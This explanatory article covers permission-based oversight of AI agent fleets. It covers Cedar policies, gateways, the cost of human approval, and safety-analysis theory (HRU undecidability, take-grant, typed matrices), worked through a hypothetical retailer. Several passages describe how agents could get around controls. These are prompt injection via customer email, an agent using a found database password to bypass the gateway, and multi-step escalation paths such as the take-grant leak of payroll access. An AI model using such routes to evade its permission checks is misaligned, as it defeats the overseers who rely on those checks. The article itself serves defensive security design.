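# Automated reasoning over authorization policies as a way to oversee large numbers of AI agents

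## What does it mean to oversee agents through their permissions?

Authorization is the part of computer security that decides "who has access to what in a multi-user system", as *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) puts it. For example, a bank's software makes an authorization decision whenever a clerk tries to open a customer's account. An authorization policy is a set of rules for deciding which requests to allow. The users were once only people and the ordinary programs they ran, but they now include AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the next step and takes it by calling tools such as a database, a refund service or an email account.

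It is hard to prove anything about what a language model will do next, but much easier to prove things about an authorization policy, which is a fairly short text in a formal language. Computer scientists have spent decades on automated reasoning, which means writing programs that prove or refute logical statements. A person who can't follow what thousands of agents do all day could still use such a program to prove or refute the statement that none of them can read the payroll. The hope is that checking a modest list of such statements could replace a large part of the work of supervision.

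A hypothetical online retailer has 3,000 agents of 12 kinds, including support agents that answer customers and issue refunds, purchasing agents that order stock, scheduling agents that plan shifts, and payroll agents that prepare wages. Each agent makes 200 tool calls a day.

### Requests and rules

When a support agent tries to refund $150 on an order, the tool call becomes an authorization request. The agent is the principal (who asks), issuing a refund is the action, the order is the resource (what the action touches), and the context contains other facts, such as the amount and the time of day. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a method in which a language model writes policies under the control of a verifier, defines a request as a tuple of these four parts.

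Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, developed Cedar, an open-source policy language with permit rules, which grant access, and forbid rules, which take it away. The retailer might write one rule that permits support agents to issue refunds of up to $200, and another that forbids every agent to refund an order more than 90 days old. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, and otherwise denies it. Cedar would therefore allow a support agent to issue a $150 refund on last week's order. It would deny the same refund on a four-month-old order, which matches both rules, because forbid overrides permit. It would also deny a purchasing agent's request for the payroll file, but only because no rule permits it, a behaviour called deny by default.

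If the retailer forgets a permit rule, deny by default limits the harm, because some agent cannot do its job and somebody soon complains. A permit rule that is too broad, or a missing forbid rule, produces no complaint. Errors inside a rule are worse still, because Cedar ignores a rule whose evaluation ends in an error. An agent loses some access if the ignored rule was a permit, and is freed from a restriction if it was a forbid. Cutler and colleagues describe a validator that catches most such errors in advance by checking each rule against a declaration of the application's data types and actions.

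### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave the subject its standard picture, the access matrix. It has a row for each domain (Lampson's word for a context with its own powers, roughly a principal), a column for each object that needs protection, and in each cell a list of what that domain may do to that object. A corner of the retailer's matrix could look like this:

| | Customer orders | Refund service | Shift plan | Payroll file |
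|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | read | issue | | |
| Purchasing agent | read | | | |
| Scheduling agent | | | read, write | |
| Payroll agent | | | read | read*, write |

The asterisk marks what Lampson called the copy flag. A domain that holds a right with the flag may copy that right into another domain's row, so the payroll agent here could give another domain read access to the payroll file. Other rules let the owner of an object add rights anywhere in the object's column, and let a domain that controls another domain remove rights from its row. Because these rules change the matrix, they make it useful for sharing but also allow a right to end up somewhere unexpected. Lampson added the flag because otherwise nothing would stop an undebugged subordinate program from "wantonly giving away access". He also wrote that a community of "friendly and infallible users" could do without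 protection, and that the reasons for protecting users from one another are just as strong for programs.

Systems don't store the matrix as a table because it would be huge and mostly empty. If the retailer keeps records on half a million customers, 3,000 agents would require at least 1.5 billion cells. Lampson described storing each row with its domain, as a list of capabilities, or each column with its object, as an access control list. A policy language goes further and replaces the cells with rules from which a computer can work out any cell on demand. Rules can also include conditions that a plain matrix cannot. For example, the word "issue" in the table leaves out the $200 limit and the 90 days.

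### Why the check sits outside the agent

Instructing the retailer's support agents never to refund more than $200 is a weak control, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains. A language model does not reliably separate commands from data, so a customer's email can include text that the model follows as a command. This attack is called prompt injection. The model can also make a harmful choice without an attack. AWS concludes that a security engineer should treat the model as an untrusted actor.

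Overseeing agents through their permissions is workable because a language model can act only through other software. The model produces text, and ordinary software around it turns some of that text into tool calls. The check belongs at that point, in a gateway that every call must pass through. Programmers could instead write checks into each tool. AWS grants that such checks are more robust than instructions to the model, but they end up scattered across many tools, where no auditor can read them together. AWS sells a gateway of the kind it recommends, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

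A request at the gateway combines facts from two sources. A signed token, which the model cannot alter, supplies the identity behind the request and attributes such as a customer's membership tier. The model's own call supplies the refund amount and the product type. Lampson made the same distinction in 1971 for an idealized system in which processes communicate only by messages. The sender supplies the contents of a message, but the system supplies the sender's identity, so no process can forge it. A policy can rely on the facts in the token, but it can only limit the values the model supplies. The retailer's rule guarantees that no support agent refunds more than $200 at a time, whatever the model writes, but it cannot establish that the customer deserved the money.

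The guarantee also covers only the traffic that goes through the gateway. An agent that finds a database password in an old configuration file could connect to the database directly, and the policy would not apply to that connection.

### The load of approving each action

A person could instead approve each agent's actions. The retailer's 3,000 agents each make 200 calls a day, which means 600,000 decisions. At 10 seconds each, these would take about 1,667 hours, or about 208 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Ten seconds is enough to read a refund amount but hardly enough to open the order history. At a minute each, the company would need 1,250 reviewers, and it presumably bought the agents to avoid hiring that many people.

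Sampling reduces the cost, since two people working a little overtime can review one call in a hundred, but it leaves 594,000 calls a day unreviewed. If they review a call afterwards, the refund has already gone out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the general point that monitoring identifies problems but doesn't itself prevent them. A large staff of approvers doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. AWS warns of approval fatigue, and *READY or Not* (2026), which treats human supervision of company agents as a cost to budget for, notes that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers aren't able to do the checking.

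Companies seem to be relying less on human approval. In October 2026 the security vendor Illumio published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of them now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. This figure includes companies that dropped approval for some decisions and kept it for others, so the shorthand sometimes used, "70% let agents act without sign-off", overstates it. In the same survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems reach data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

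Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, adds that the respondents came from 10 markets and that 69% thought limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only 25% chose an explicit definition of what agents may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share of any option. These are managers' reports about their own companies, and Illumio sells the kind of strict access limits it recommends. A second vendor's survey had similar results. *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (SecureWorld, 2026) describes a poll of 202 IT and security leaders by the research firm EMA for Cequence Security. In that poll, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but 33% had done the work to make sure.

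### Judging outputs and limiting reach

AI safety researchers discuss the shortage of human attention under the name "scalable oversight", which has had two meanings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes both. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term for a problem mainly of quantity, which was how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively when training a model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a problem mainly of difficulty, which is how to oversee systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of what a task requires. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, names both quantity and difficulty as sources of the problem, because frequent human evaluation is expensive and complex behaviour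 is hard to evaluate.

Most oversight research has focused on work that is difficult to judge. In debate, two models argue for and against an answer and a person judges the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, people train evaluators that help them supervise stronger evaluators. Process supervision scores the steps of reasoning as well as the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews all three and considers it too early to rank them for agents in production, partly because open-ended agent work often lacks steps with a checkable answer.

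All these methods examine something the model has produced. Bowman and colleagues, for instance, gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chat assistant. With the assistant's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did by themselves. That is real progress in the quality of judgements, but it does not by itself reduce their number. A support agent's refund is seldom hard to judge, and the retailer's difficulty is that it has 600,000 of them. Bodkin and colleagues, writing about AI-generated code in AI laboratories, argue that volume will overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand the code. They say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output. Many companies will hand the judging to other AI systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI*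 objects that the monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor.

To oversee agents through their permissions, the retailer's security officer reads statements about what the agents can do: no support agent can read payroll, no agent can refund an order that is twice as old as the 90-day limit, and only purchasing agents can commit money to suppliers. The officer's work grows with the number of kinds of agent and the number of rules. If the retailer goes from 3,000 agents to 6,000 of the same 12 kinds, the approvals double to 1.2 million a day, but the list of statements stays the same. This approach helps only if, as AWS puts it, it is "more straightforward to reason about the policies than about the agent's behavior".

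Statements about what agents are permitted to do don't show how well they do it. A support agent can send a $40 refund to the wrong customer, or be rude, without exceeding its permissions. To judge the quality of the agents' work, someone still has to look at it. Permissions limit what can go wrong when nobody is looking, and how much they limit it depends on how tightly the company can restrict the agents while keeping them useful.

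### Enforcement, policy analysis and safety analysis

People who say that a company has "verified" its agents' permissions may have any of three questions in mind, and some of the answers are much more useful than others.

Enforcement is the decision on one actual request. Support agent 417 asks at 14:05 to refund $150 on an order from last week, and the gateway checks the rules and allows the call. It will make 600,000 of these decisions today, and each takes only a simple check. But the gateway applies whatever policy is in place, so if someone has written a rule that lets support agents read payroll, it will let them.

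Policy analysis covers every request that one fixed policy could receive. The retailer's officer states an invariant, a statement that must hold for every request, such as "no support agent can read payroll". Testing cannot establish an invariant because each test checks only one request. With half a million customers and refunds of up to $200, counted in cents, even a single agent can make 10 billion different refund requests.

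The officer can avoid the counting by using an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values could make a logical formula true. The formula may involve numbers, strings and similar data. The officer's software gives the solver a formula that means "this request comes from a support agent, it asks to read payroll, and the policy allows it". If no values can make the formula true, no such request exists and the invariant holds. If some can, the solver returns them as a counterexample, a concrete request that breaks the invariant. This is often more useful than a bare "no" because it gives the officer a particular agent and file to consider.

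The same technique can compare an old policy with a new one. AWS gives an example that could have come from the retailer. One rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order contains limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exception applies only when the order also exceeds 200 items. Adding this condition makes the policy more permissive because it narrows the exception. The new policy allows everything the old one did, as well as orders the old one denied, such as one for 73 limited-edition items. Cutler and colleagues show the opposite mistake in a to-do list application, where a rewritten rule meant to stop interns from creating lists also stopped them from seeing the lists they owned. There too, the solver returned a specific request that one version allowed and the other denied.

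How far the officer can trust such an analysis depends on whether it is sound and complete. A sound analysis never calls an unsafe policy safe. The officer needs soundness most, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects every policy is sound. Completeness means never calling a safe policy unsafe. Without it, the officer gets false alarms, and people who get enough false alarms stop reading them. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its translation into solver formulas is both sound and complete, and they write that no earlier authorization language had such a translation.

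Safety analysis, unlike analysis of the current policy, checks whether any sequence of permission changes could give someone a certain right. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formulates this question using a version of the access matrix in which simple commands create objects and enter or delete rights. Suppose the retailer's scheduling agents may move any agent into the auditors group when the auditors are short-staffed, and the payroll agent may open the payroll file to auditors at the end of a quarter. Policy analysis will prove that no rule in today's policy lets a support agent read payroll. But if a scheduling agent moves support agent 417 into the auditors group and the payroll agent then opens the file, each acting within its rights, support agent 417 can read everyone's wages.

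Two changes are easy to trace on paper. But Harrison and colleagues proved that the general question, over any set of commands and any number of steps, is undecidable. This means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs, though many particular cases are simple to answer.

The retailer can avoid most of this by letting only its own staff change the rules and by running the policy analysis again on each proposed version before it takes effect. The analysis would reveal the leak above, because the solver, when asked about the new rule for auditors, would produce a support agent who was also an auditor. This only works while agents cannot rewrite the permissions themselves, and some companies are ready to let them. In Illumio's survey, according to Lagonsin, 26% of respondents were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access permissions without supervision.

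## Why is the general safety question undecidable?

Anyone could trace the two-step leak through the auditors group on paper. To prove something about every possible set of permission changes, Harrison and colleagues needed a model that covered most protection schemes of their time but was simple enough for theorems. They deliberately left out general computation and modeled only who has which right to what. Their theorem is surprising because it shows that granting and removing rights is enough to carry out general computation.

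### Commands that change the matrix

A protection system in this model has a finite list of rights, such as read, write and own, and a finite list of commands. It also has an access matrix like Lampson's, with a row for each subject (the model's word for a principal). Subjects are also objects, so one agent can hold rights over another.

A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and then carries out a fixed series of operations. There are six operations: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, and create or destroy a subject or an object. Commands have no loops or branches, and they cannot check that a right is absent.

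Suppose the retailer lets its agents create helpers and pass on the right to read a file. In this notation the command would be:

```
command SPAWN(parent, child, file)
  if read in (parent, file)
  then create subject child
       enter own into (parent, child)
       enter read into (child, file)
end
```

If the payroll agent runs SPAWN on the payroll file, the matrix gains a row and a column for the helper, and the helper can read the file. The helper then also meets the command's condition, so it can create its own helper, and so on without limit.

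A command leaks a right when it enters the right into a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands, of any length, leaks that right. The retailer's matrix is therefore unsafe for the read right, but this alone is no cause for alarm, since every useful system lets some subjects pass on rights. Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe, so that any remaining leak involves only untrusted subjects.

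Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, object to deleting trusted subjects from the matrix, because a trusted subject can still serve as an intermediary. For example, a command might let one agent read whatever another agent can read, provided it has the right to query that agent. A support agent with the right to query the trusted payroll agent could then read the payroll file, but deleting the payroll agent's row would hide this leak. They instead leave trusted subjects in the matrix and assume only that these subjects never start a command.

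### A Turing machine made of rights

A Turing machine is an idealized computer. It has an endless tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that sits at one cell, a current state, and a finite table of transitions. A transition might be "in state q, on reading 0, write 1, move left and go to state p". A Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state and stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own text, then loops forever if the algorithm predicts that the program will stop, and stops otherwise. The algorithm's prediction about that program would therefore be wrong.

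Harrison and colleagues showed how to turn any Turing machine into a protection system. Each tape cell that the head has visited becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject for the cell under the head holds another right over itself, which represents the machine's state. The last subject also holds a right called "end" over itself.

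Take a tape with two cells that hold 1 and 0, with the head at the second cell and the machine in state q:

| Before | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| **s1** | 1 | own |
| **s2** | | 0, q, end |

The transition quoted above becomes this command:

```
command MOVE(s, t)
  if own in (s, t) and q in (t, t) and 0 in (t, t)
  then delete q from (t, t)
       delete 0 from (t, t)
       enter p into (s, s)
       enter 1 into (t, t)
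end
```

Running it on s1 and s2 changes the symbol, the state and the position of the head:

| After | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| **s1** | 1, p | own |
| **s2** | | 1, end |

A move to the right works the same way unless the head is at the last subject. In that case, a second command creates a new subject, gives it the blank symbol, the new state and the "end" right, and makes the old last subject its owner. The machine never has more than one possible transition, so at most one command can run at each step, and the matrix follows the machine exactly.

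Some command leaks the right for the machine's final state, by entering it into a cell, exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every protection system would therefore decide which Turing machines stop, which no algorithm can do. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a small gap in this argument. A machine that starts in its final state has already stopped, but its matrix never changes, so no right leaks. Checking for this case first closes the gap.

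Harrison and colleagues showed that safety can be undecidable even for a single protection system. They encoded a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine from a description on its tape, as one fixed set of commands. No algorithm, even one designed for those commands, can correctly decide safety for every starting matrix.

The theorem concerns what the commands permit. The model lets any subject run any command whose conditions hold, so whether a leak is possible doesn't depend on how intelligent the retailer's agents are, though a clever agent is more likely to find it. Other results concern what agents will do. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization for language-model agents, argues that predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action is equivalent to predicting whether a program stops. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot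 Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can predict whether an agent with a general computing device will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. Their proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one.

A gateway can block support agents from payroll without any such prediction, but it cannot detect the purpose of a request it allows. In an example from *SoK*, an agent with permission to read email might summarize meeting notes or pick out password-reset links.

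### What happens when the commands are limited

The theorem assumes unlimited storage, which real computers don't have. Capping the number of agents makes the safety question decidable, but it can still be hard to answer. Harrison and colleagues considered systems without any create operations, where safety is decidable because the matrix can't grow and so has a finite number of possible contents. That number can be very large. Even the four-agent table in the previous section has 4 rows, 8 columns (four agents and four resources) and 4 rights, if "read with the copy flag" counts as a separate right. That makes 128 yes-or-no entries and about 3 × 10^38 possible matrices. Deciding safety for systems without create operations is complete for polynomial space (PSPACE-complete), which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and it probably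 needs exponential time.

The general safety question remains undecidable even without the delete and destroy operations, according to *ECS 235B, Foundations of Information and Computer Security* (2014), a set of university course slides. A system that cannot erase its tape can still write each new version of the tape on newly created subjects. Safety becomes decidable if each command has at most one condition and the system cannot destroy subjects or objects, even if it can delete rights. Allowing two conditions per command makes the general question undecidable again.

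Harrison and colleagues also proved that the safety question is decidable when each command performs only one operation. Such a command can create a subject or enter a right, but not both, so a new subject starts with no rights. Commands test only for rights, so creating more than one subject doesn't help produce a leak. By the paper's formula, the shortest leak takes at most g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1 steps, where g is the number of rights, s the number of subjects and o the number of objects. For the four-agent table the limit is 181 steps, so a computer can stop searching after that.

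| Limit on the commands | Is safety decidable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No delete or destroy operations | No |
| No delete or destroy operations, at most one condition | Yes |
| No destroy operations, at most one condition | Yes |
| No create operations | Yes, but PSPACE-complete |
| One operation per command | Yes; detecting a leak is NP-complete if the commands are part of the input |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. For any fixed set of single-operation commands, however, Harrison and colleagues say the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. They call this class "not terribly realistic", and the retailer's SPAWN command falls outside it because it has three operations.

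Researchers still use the single-operation assumption. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) apply it to Next Generation Access Control, an American standard in which access depends on paths through a graph of users, resources and their attributes. They also assume a finite supply of possible users and resources. Even with both assumptions, deciding safety is coNP-complete, so detecting a leak is NP-complete. Their algorithm does much better than brute force, but mutually exclusive attributes slow it down badly. Companies may use such attributes for good reasons, such as preventing the same person from both preparing and authorizing paychecks.

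### Two meanings of "safe"

Harrison and colleagues ask informally whether a right can appear in a place "where it did not exist before". Tripunitara and Li noticed that "before" could mean just before the command runs or at the start, and that the formal definition uses the first meaning. Suppose a scheduling agent loses access to the shift plan on Friday and gets it back on Monday. The agent has only the access it started with, but under the formal definition the system has leaked a right.

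This ambiguity led to an error. The original proof about single-operation commands assumed that deletions could be left out because they never matter to a leak. Tripunitara and Li give a counterexample with one subject, which holds a right over itself, and two commands, one to remove the right and one to enter it. A leak can occur only if the right is removed first. Several popular textbooks had reproduced the faulty proof. Tripunitara and Li repaired it with slightly higher limits on the number of steps, and the NP result still holds.

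They prefer a definition they call simple safety. A system is unsafe in this sense if a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start and still be there when the command finishes. The original proof is correct under this definition. Simple safety is closer to what most people would mean by "safety", but it ignores a right that a command enters and then deletes before it finishes. Harrison and colleagues deliberately counted such cases as unsafe, because a program could copy the data before the right was deleted. The retailer's officer might well agree with them about the payroll file, since an agent could read it with only a second of access.

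The officer would also want to ask about a particular agent and file, such as whether support agent 417 can ever read payroll. Harrison and colleagues had tried to connect their general question to the question about a particular object, but Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in the construction. The construction also went in the wrong direction, because translating a question into an undecidable one doesn't show that the original is undecidable. Tripunitara and Li supplied translations in the useful direction and proved that simple safety is undecidable even for one named subject, object and right. Papers published between the two had asserted this without proof.

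### Proving safety and searching for leaks

People can still prove that particular systems are safe, sometimes in a few lines. Tripunitara and Li describe a system in which Alice owns a file and subjects can create other subjects and files without limit. The only command that grants read access requires the granter to have read access already. Nobody has it at the start, so no sequence of commands, however long, can give it to anyone.

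Harrison and colleagues compare the safety question with the question of whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can decide this for every grammar, but there is a test that proves many grammars unambiguous, and most programming languages have a grammar that passes it. They had found no comparably useful test for protection systems and expected one to be very hard to find.

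Proving that a leak exists is easier than proving safety. A program can try every sequence of one command, then every sequence of two, and so on, and it will eventually find a leak if there is one. If there is none, the search may never end. This method is too slow to be practical when a leak needs many steps, so *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (Amthor, 2017) describes a guided search called DEPSEARCH.

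DEPSEARCH first builds a graph of the commands, with an arrow from one command to another if the first enters a right that the second requires. It adds an artificial command at the start to represent the current matrix and one at the end to represent the leak. It then follows the paths between the two, fills in actual subjects and objects, and runs the resulting sequences on the model. At the retailer, one path would lead from the command that puts an agent into the auditors group to the command that opens payroll to auditors. The search would skip commands that lie on no path to the leak, such as one for sharing shift plans.

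Amthor, who helped develop DEPSEARCH, reports that it has found leaks even in the hardest cases, where each command in a long sequence depends on the one before. He also adapts it to SELinux, a security system for Linux. But DEPSEARCH can never confirm that a system is safe. If it runs for a week at the retailer and finds nothing, the officer learns that any leak is probably well hidden, which is useful but falls short of the assurance the officer wanted that there is no leak.

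### Do agent platforms have the ingredients?

The undecidability proof needs subjects that act as tape cells and commands that pass a state from one to the next, and no administrator would set up permissions this way. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (Collins, Cumberland et al., 2026) reports that Matt Bishop's computer security textbook calls the construction deliberately artificial and its assumptions impractical for real systems. Bishop's chapter on the subject, *Foundational Results*, opens more mildly, saying that security is undecidable "in the most general abstract case" and that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security can be decided in linear time in the same year as the proof.

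The theorem concerns all protection systems, so an artificial construction is enough to prove it, but that construction is weak evidence about any particular system. However, a system can be capable of arbitrary computation even if its designers didn't intend it. Collins and colleagues cite earlier work that found arbitrary computation in the metadata of program files and in the way processors handle memory faults.

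One could argue from this that the theorem matters more now than it did in 1976. On some platforms, AI agents can create other agents, give them rights and edit permissions, often without a person involved. The proof relies on the same features: an unlimited supply of new subjects, commands that create a subject and give it rights in one step, and rights that can be granted and removed. By this argument, safety is also undecidable for platforms that have these features.

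The argument fails as it stands, because Li and Tripunitara have a counterexample. Their algorithm decides safety for a scheme by Graham and Denning, which builds on Lampson's matrix, even though subjects in that scheme can create subjects, grant and delete rights, and transfer ownership. The algorithm's running time grows at most with the cube of the input's size. For an existing payroll file, it checks whether the agent already has the right, whether any untrusted subject can copy that right, and whether any untrusted subject owns the file directly or through a chain of owners. Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever users control access to their own resources.

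The argument left out the need for freedom to write new commands with any combination of conditions, which the Graham-Denning scheme lacks. Each transition of the Turing machine needs a command that checks several rights together and treats them as data. A platform with a fixed menu of ownership-based delegation commands may be as tractable as the Graham-Denning scheme. The argument is more plausible for a platform whose customers, or their agents, can write rules such as "when an agent has tag A and its parent has tag B, create a helper with tag C and remove tag A". To settle the matter, someone would have to encode a Turing machine in the rules of an actual agent platform.

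The retailer's engineers could start by listing every command that changes permissions. If SPAWN is the only one, safety is decidable, because SPAWN has one condition and destroys nothing. But the leak through the auditors group involves a command with two conditions. It checks both that the payroll agent may share the file and that the other agent is an auditor. This command puts the retailer outside the class of systems for which an algorithm is guaranteed to work. Its engineers may still be able to prove their own short list of commands safe, with an argument like the one about Alice's file. If agents can add commands to the list, the engineers would need a new proof after each addition, and no general method is certain to find one.

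## Which restricted models make the question answerable?

The retailer's engineers can avoid the undecidability proof by fixing the form of the commands in advance. In 1977 Lipton and Snyder showed that, for one small set of fixed rules, a computer can answer every safety question very quickly. *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (Garrison, Lee and Hinrichs, 2013) traces the idea that "the most capable system is not always the right choice" to the contrast between this result and the undecidability proof.

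Later researchers tried to restrict their models less. Some limited which agents can create which others, some limited the conditions a rule may contain, and some assumed that certain people would check the consequences before changing their own rules.

### Take-grant: four fixed rules

Lipton and Snyder's take-grant model represents a system as a graph. Every subject and object is a point, and an arrow from A to B carries the rights that A holds over B. Besides ordinary rights such as read, there are two special rights, take and grant. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing the graph, in which A is always a subject:

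- **Take:** if A has the take right over B, A can copy to itself any right that B holds over C.
- **Grant:** if A has the grant right over B, A can copy to B any right that A holds over C.
- **Create:** A can create a new subject or object and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** A can give up any right that it holds over B.

Objects can hold rights too. A folder of access tokens is an example, since whoever can take from the folder can use the tokens.

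Suppose an orchestrating agent at the retailer divides up the monthly wage run among other agents. It can read the payroll file, and it has the take right over a sub-agent so that it can use whatever the sub-agent has access to. The sub-agent has no rights at all. It looks as if rights can only travel up to the orchestrator, because nobody has a grant right over the sub-agent. But the payroll right can travel down in four steps:

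| Step | What happens | New arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | orchestrator → sub-agent: take; orchestrator → payroll file: read |
| 1 | The sub-agent creates a folder | sub-agent → folder: take, grant |
| 2 | The orchestrator takes the grant right over the folder from the sub-agent | orchestrator → folder: grant |
| 3 | The orchestrator grants the folder its right to read payroll | folder → payroll file: read |
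| 4 | The sub-agent takes this right from the folder | sub-agent → payroll file: read |

The sub-agent can now read everyone's wages. A similar sequence moves rights backwards along a grant arrow. As Bishop points out, when two subjects cooperate, it makes no difference which way the arrow between them points or whether it is a take or a grant.

The fast algorithm relies on this symmetry. An "island" is a group of subjects connected by take or grant arrows, in either direction, and any right that one member holds can reach every other member. Rights can also pass between islands over "bridges". A bridge is a chain of take arrows with at most one grant arrow among them. The arrows must point in suitable directions, and the chain may run through passive objects such as folders. To find out whether an agent could ever read payroll, the algorithm looks for a holder of the right, a subject that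 can collect it from that holder, and a series of islands and bridges that leads to the agent.

All of these conditions concern the starting graph. Agents may later create any number of helpers and folders, but the algorithm never has to consider them, so its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the starting graph.

The sub-agent got the right only because the orchestrator cooperated in steps 2 and 3. A well-behaved orchestrator would not do this, but a prompt injection might cause it to. The officer may therefore also want to know whether an agent could steal the right, which means obtaining it without any original holder granting it to anyone. To do so, the agent, or a subject that can pass rights to it, must be able to get the take right over a holder. Nobody has that right over the orchestrator, so the sub-agent cannot steal access to payroll. If the retailer adds a recovery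 agent to continue the orchestrator's work after a crash, and gives it the take right over the orchestrator, the recovery agent can take the payroll right in one step. Deciding whether theft is possible also takes linear time.

Information can also leak without any transfer of rights. For example, the orchestrator might read the payroll file and write a summary into a folder that the sub-agent can already read. An officer who checks only transfers of rights would miss such leaks. Bishop handles them with separate rules, which add dotted arrows to the graph for possible flows of information.

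The model can be analysed quickly partly because it is crude. A take right over an agent covers everything the agent holds, and no rule can depend on a condition such as "only if the other agent is an auditor". If one supervising agent had the take right over all the others, the whole fleet would form a single island, and the algorithm would report that any agent could obtain any right. That result would be correct under the four rules but of very little use to the officer. Engineers also cannot easily adjust the rules, because small changes to them lead to dramatically different behaviour, as Sandhu (1992) warns in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*.

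### Types and the order of creation

Sandhu wanted a model that kept most of the freedom of the access matrix but had an algorithm for deciding safety. His model keeps the commands of Harrison and colleagues and adds types. Each subject or object gets a permanent type when it is created, and each command states the types of its parameters.

The types make it possible to restrict creation. In a graph of the types, an arrow runs from type U to type V if some command creates a V and involves an existing U. The system is acyclic if no path of arrows leads from a type back to itself. For example, the retailer could let orchestrators create workers and workers create checkers, while checkers create nothing. The SPAWN command makes the system cyclic if parent and child have the same type. Sandhu writes that the method also extends to a type that creates its own kind, provided the child is no more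 powerful than the parent, but he omits the details. SPAWN looks like a good candidate for this extension, because the child can read only a file that its parent could already read.

Sandhu also excludes commands that delete rights or destroy subjects and objects. Every company needs to revoke access, but the analysis can ignore most revocation. If somebody can grant the right again, the worst case is the same as if nobody had revoked it. For example, a scheduling agent that removes another agent from the auditors group can put it back, so the officer can ignore the removal. This reasoning fails for a command that transfers a right from one agent to another so that the giver loses it, and for a right that expires after a fixed number of uses, such as permission to issue three refunds.

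With both restrictions in place, the algorithm first sorts the creating commands so that parents come before children, and runs each command once for every possible combination of parents. It then runs all the other commands until the matrix stops changing. The final matrix contains every right that any of the original subjects could obtain, so the officer only needs to look up the relevant cell.

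If the retailer starts with 20 orchestrators, and each creating command has a single parent, the first stage adds 20 workers and 20 checkers. The orchestrators may start thousands of workers a day, but one worker per orchestrator is enough for the analysis. All workers with the same parent are subject to the same commands, and rights only accumulate, so this one worker can collect every right that any of them could have. The method does not work with cycles because there is always another generation to add.

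Deciding safety in this model is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even if nothing is ever created. The difficulty comes from commands that check many cells at once. Sandhu proves that when each command has at most three parameters, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the starting matrix.

This result helps the retailer with the leak through the auditors group. The command that opens payroll to auditors has two conditions, which put the retailer outside the earlier classes with a guaranteed algorithm, but the typed model doesn't limit the number of conditions. That command has three parameters (the payroll agent, the other agent and the file), and the command that adds an agent to the auditors has two. If the retailer's other commands have at most three parameters and its creation order is acyclic, an efficient algorithm will find the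 leak and confirm that a repair has closed it.

Sandhu considers acyclic creation, with the exception for a type that creates its own kind, enough for practical policies without irreversible deletion. He supports this with earlier work and one worked example, a military rule that a document's author controls who may read it. This is fairly thin evidence about software whose agents constantly start other agents. In *Safety Analysis of the Dynamic-Typed Access Matrix Model*, Soshi (2000) later extends the model by letting an object's type change during its life, so that the model can describe systems in which rights disappear.

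### Administering roles

Large organizations usually give permissions to roles, such as cashier or accountant, and then assign people to those roles. Li and Tripunitara (2004), in *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, mention a system at Dresdner Bank with around 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. No single officer can manage that many assignments, so organizations delegate the work to administrators. This raises the safety question again: could the administrators, each acting within their powers, give someone a role that person should never have?

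Most research on this question uses a scheme called URA97. Each assignment rule specifies who may assign a role, which role they may assign, and what condition the recipient's existing roles must meet. At the retailer, one rule might let scheduling agents add an agent to the auditors if that agent is in the reporting team and not in payroll. Separate rules specify who may remove members from a role.

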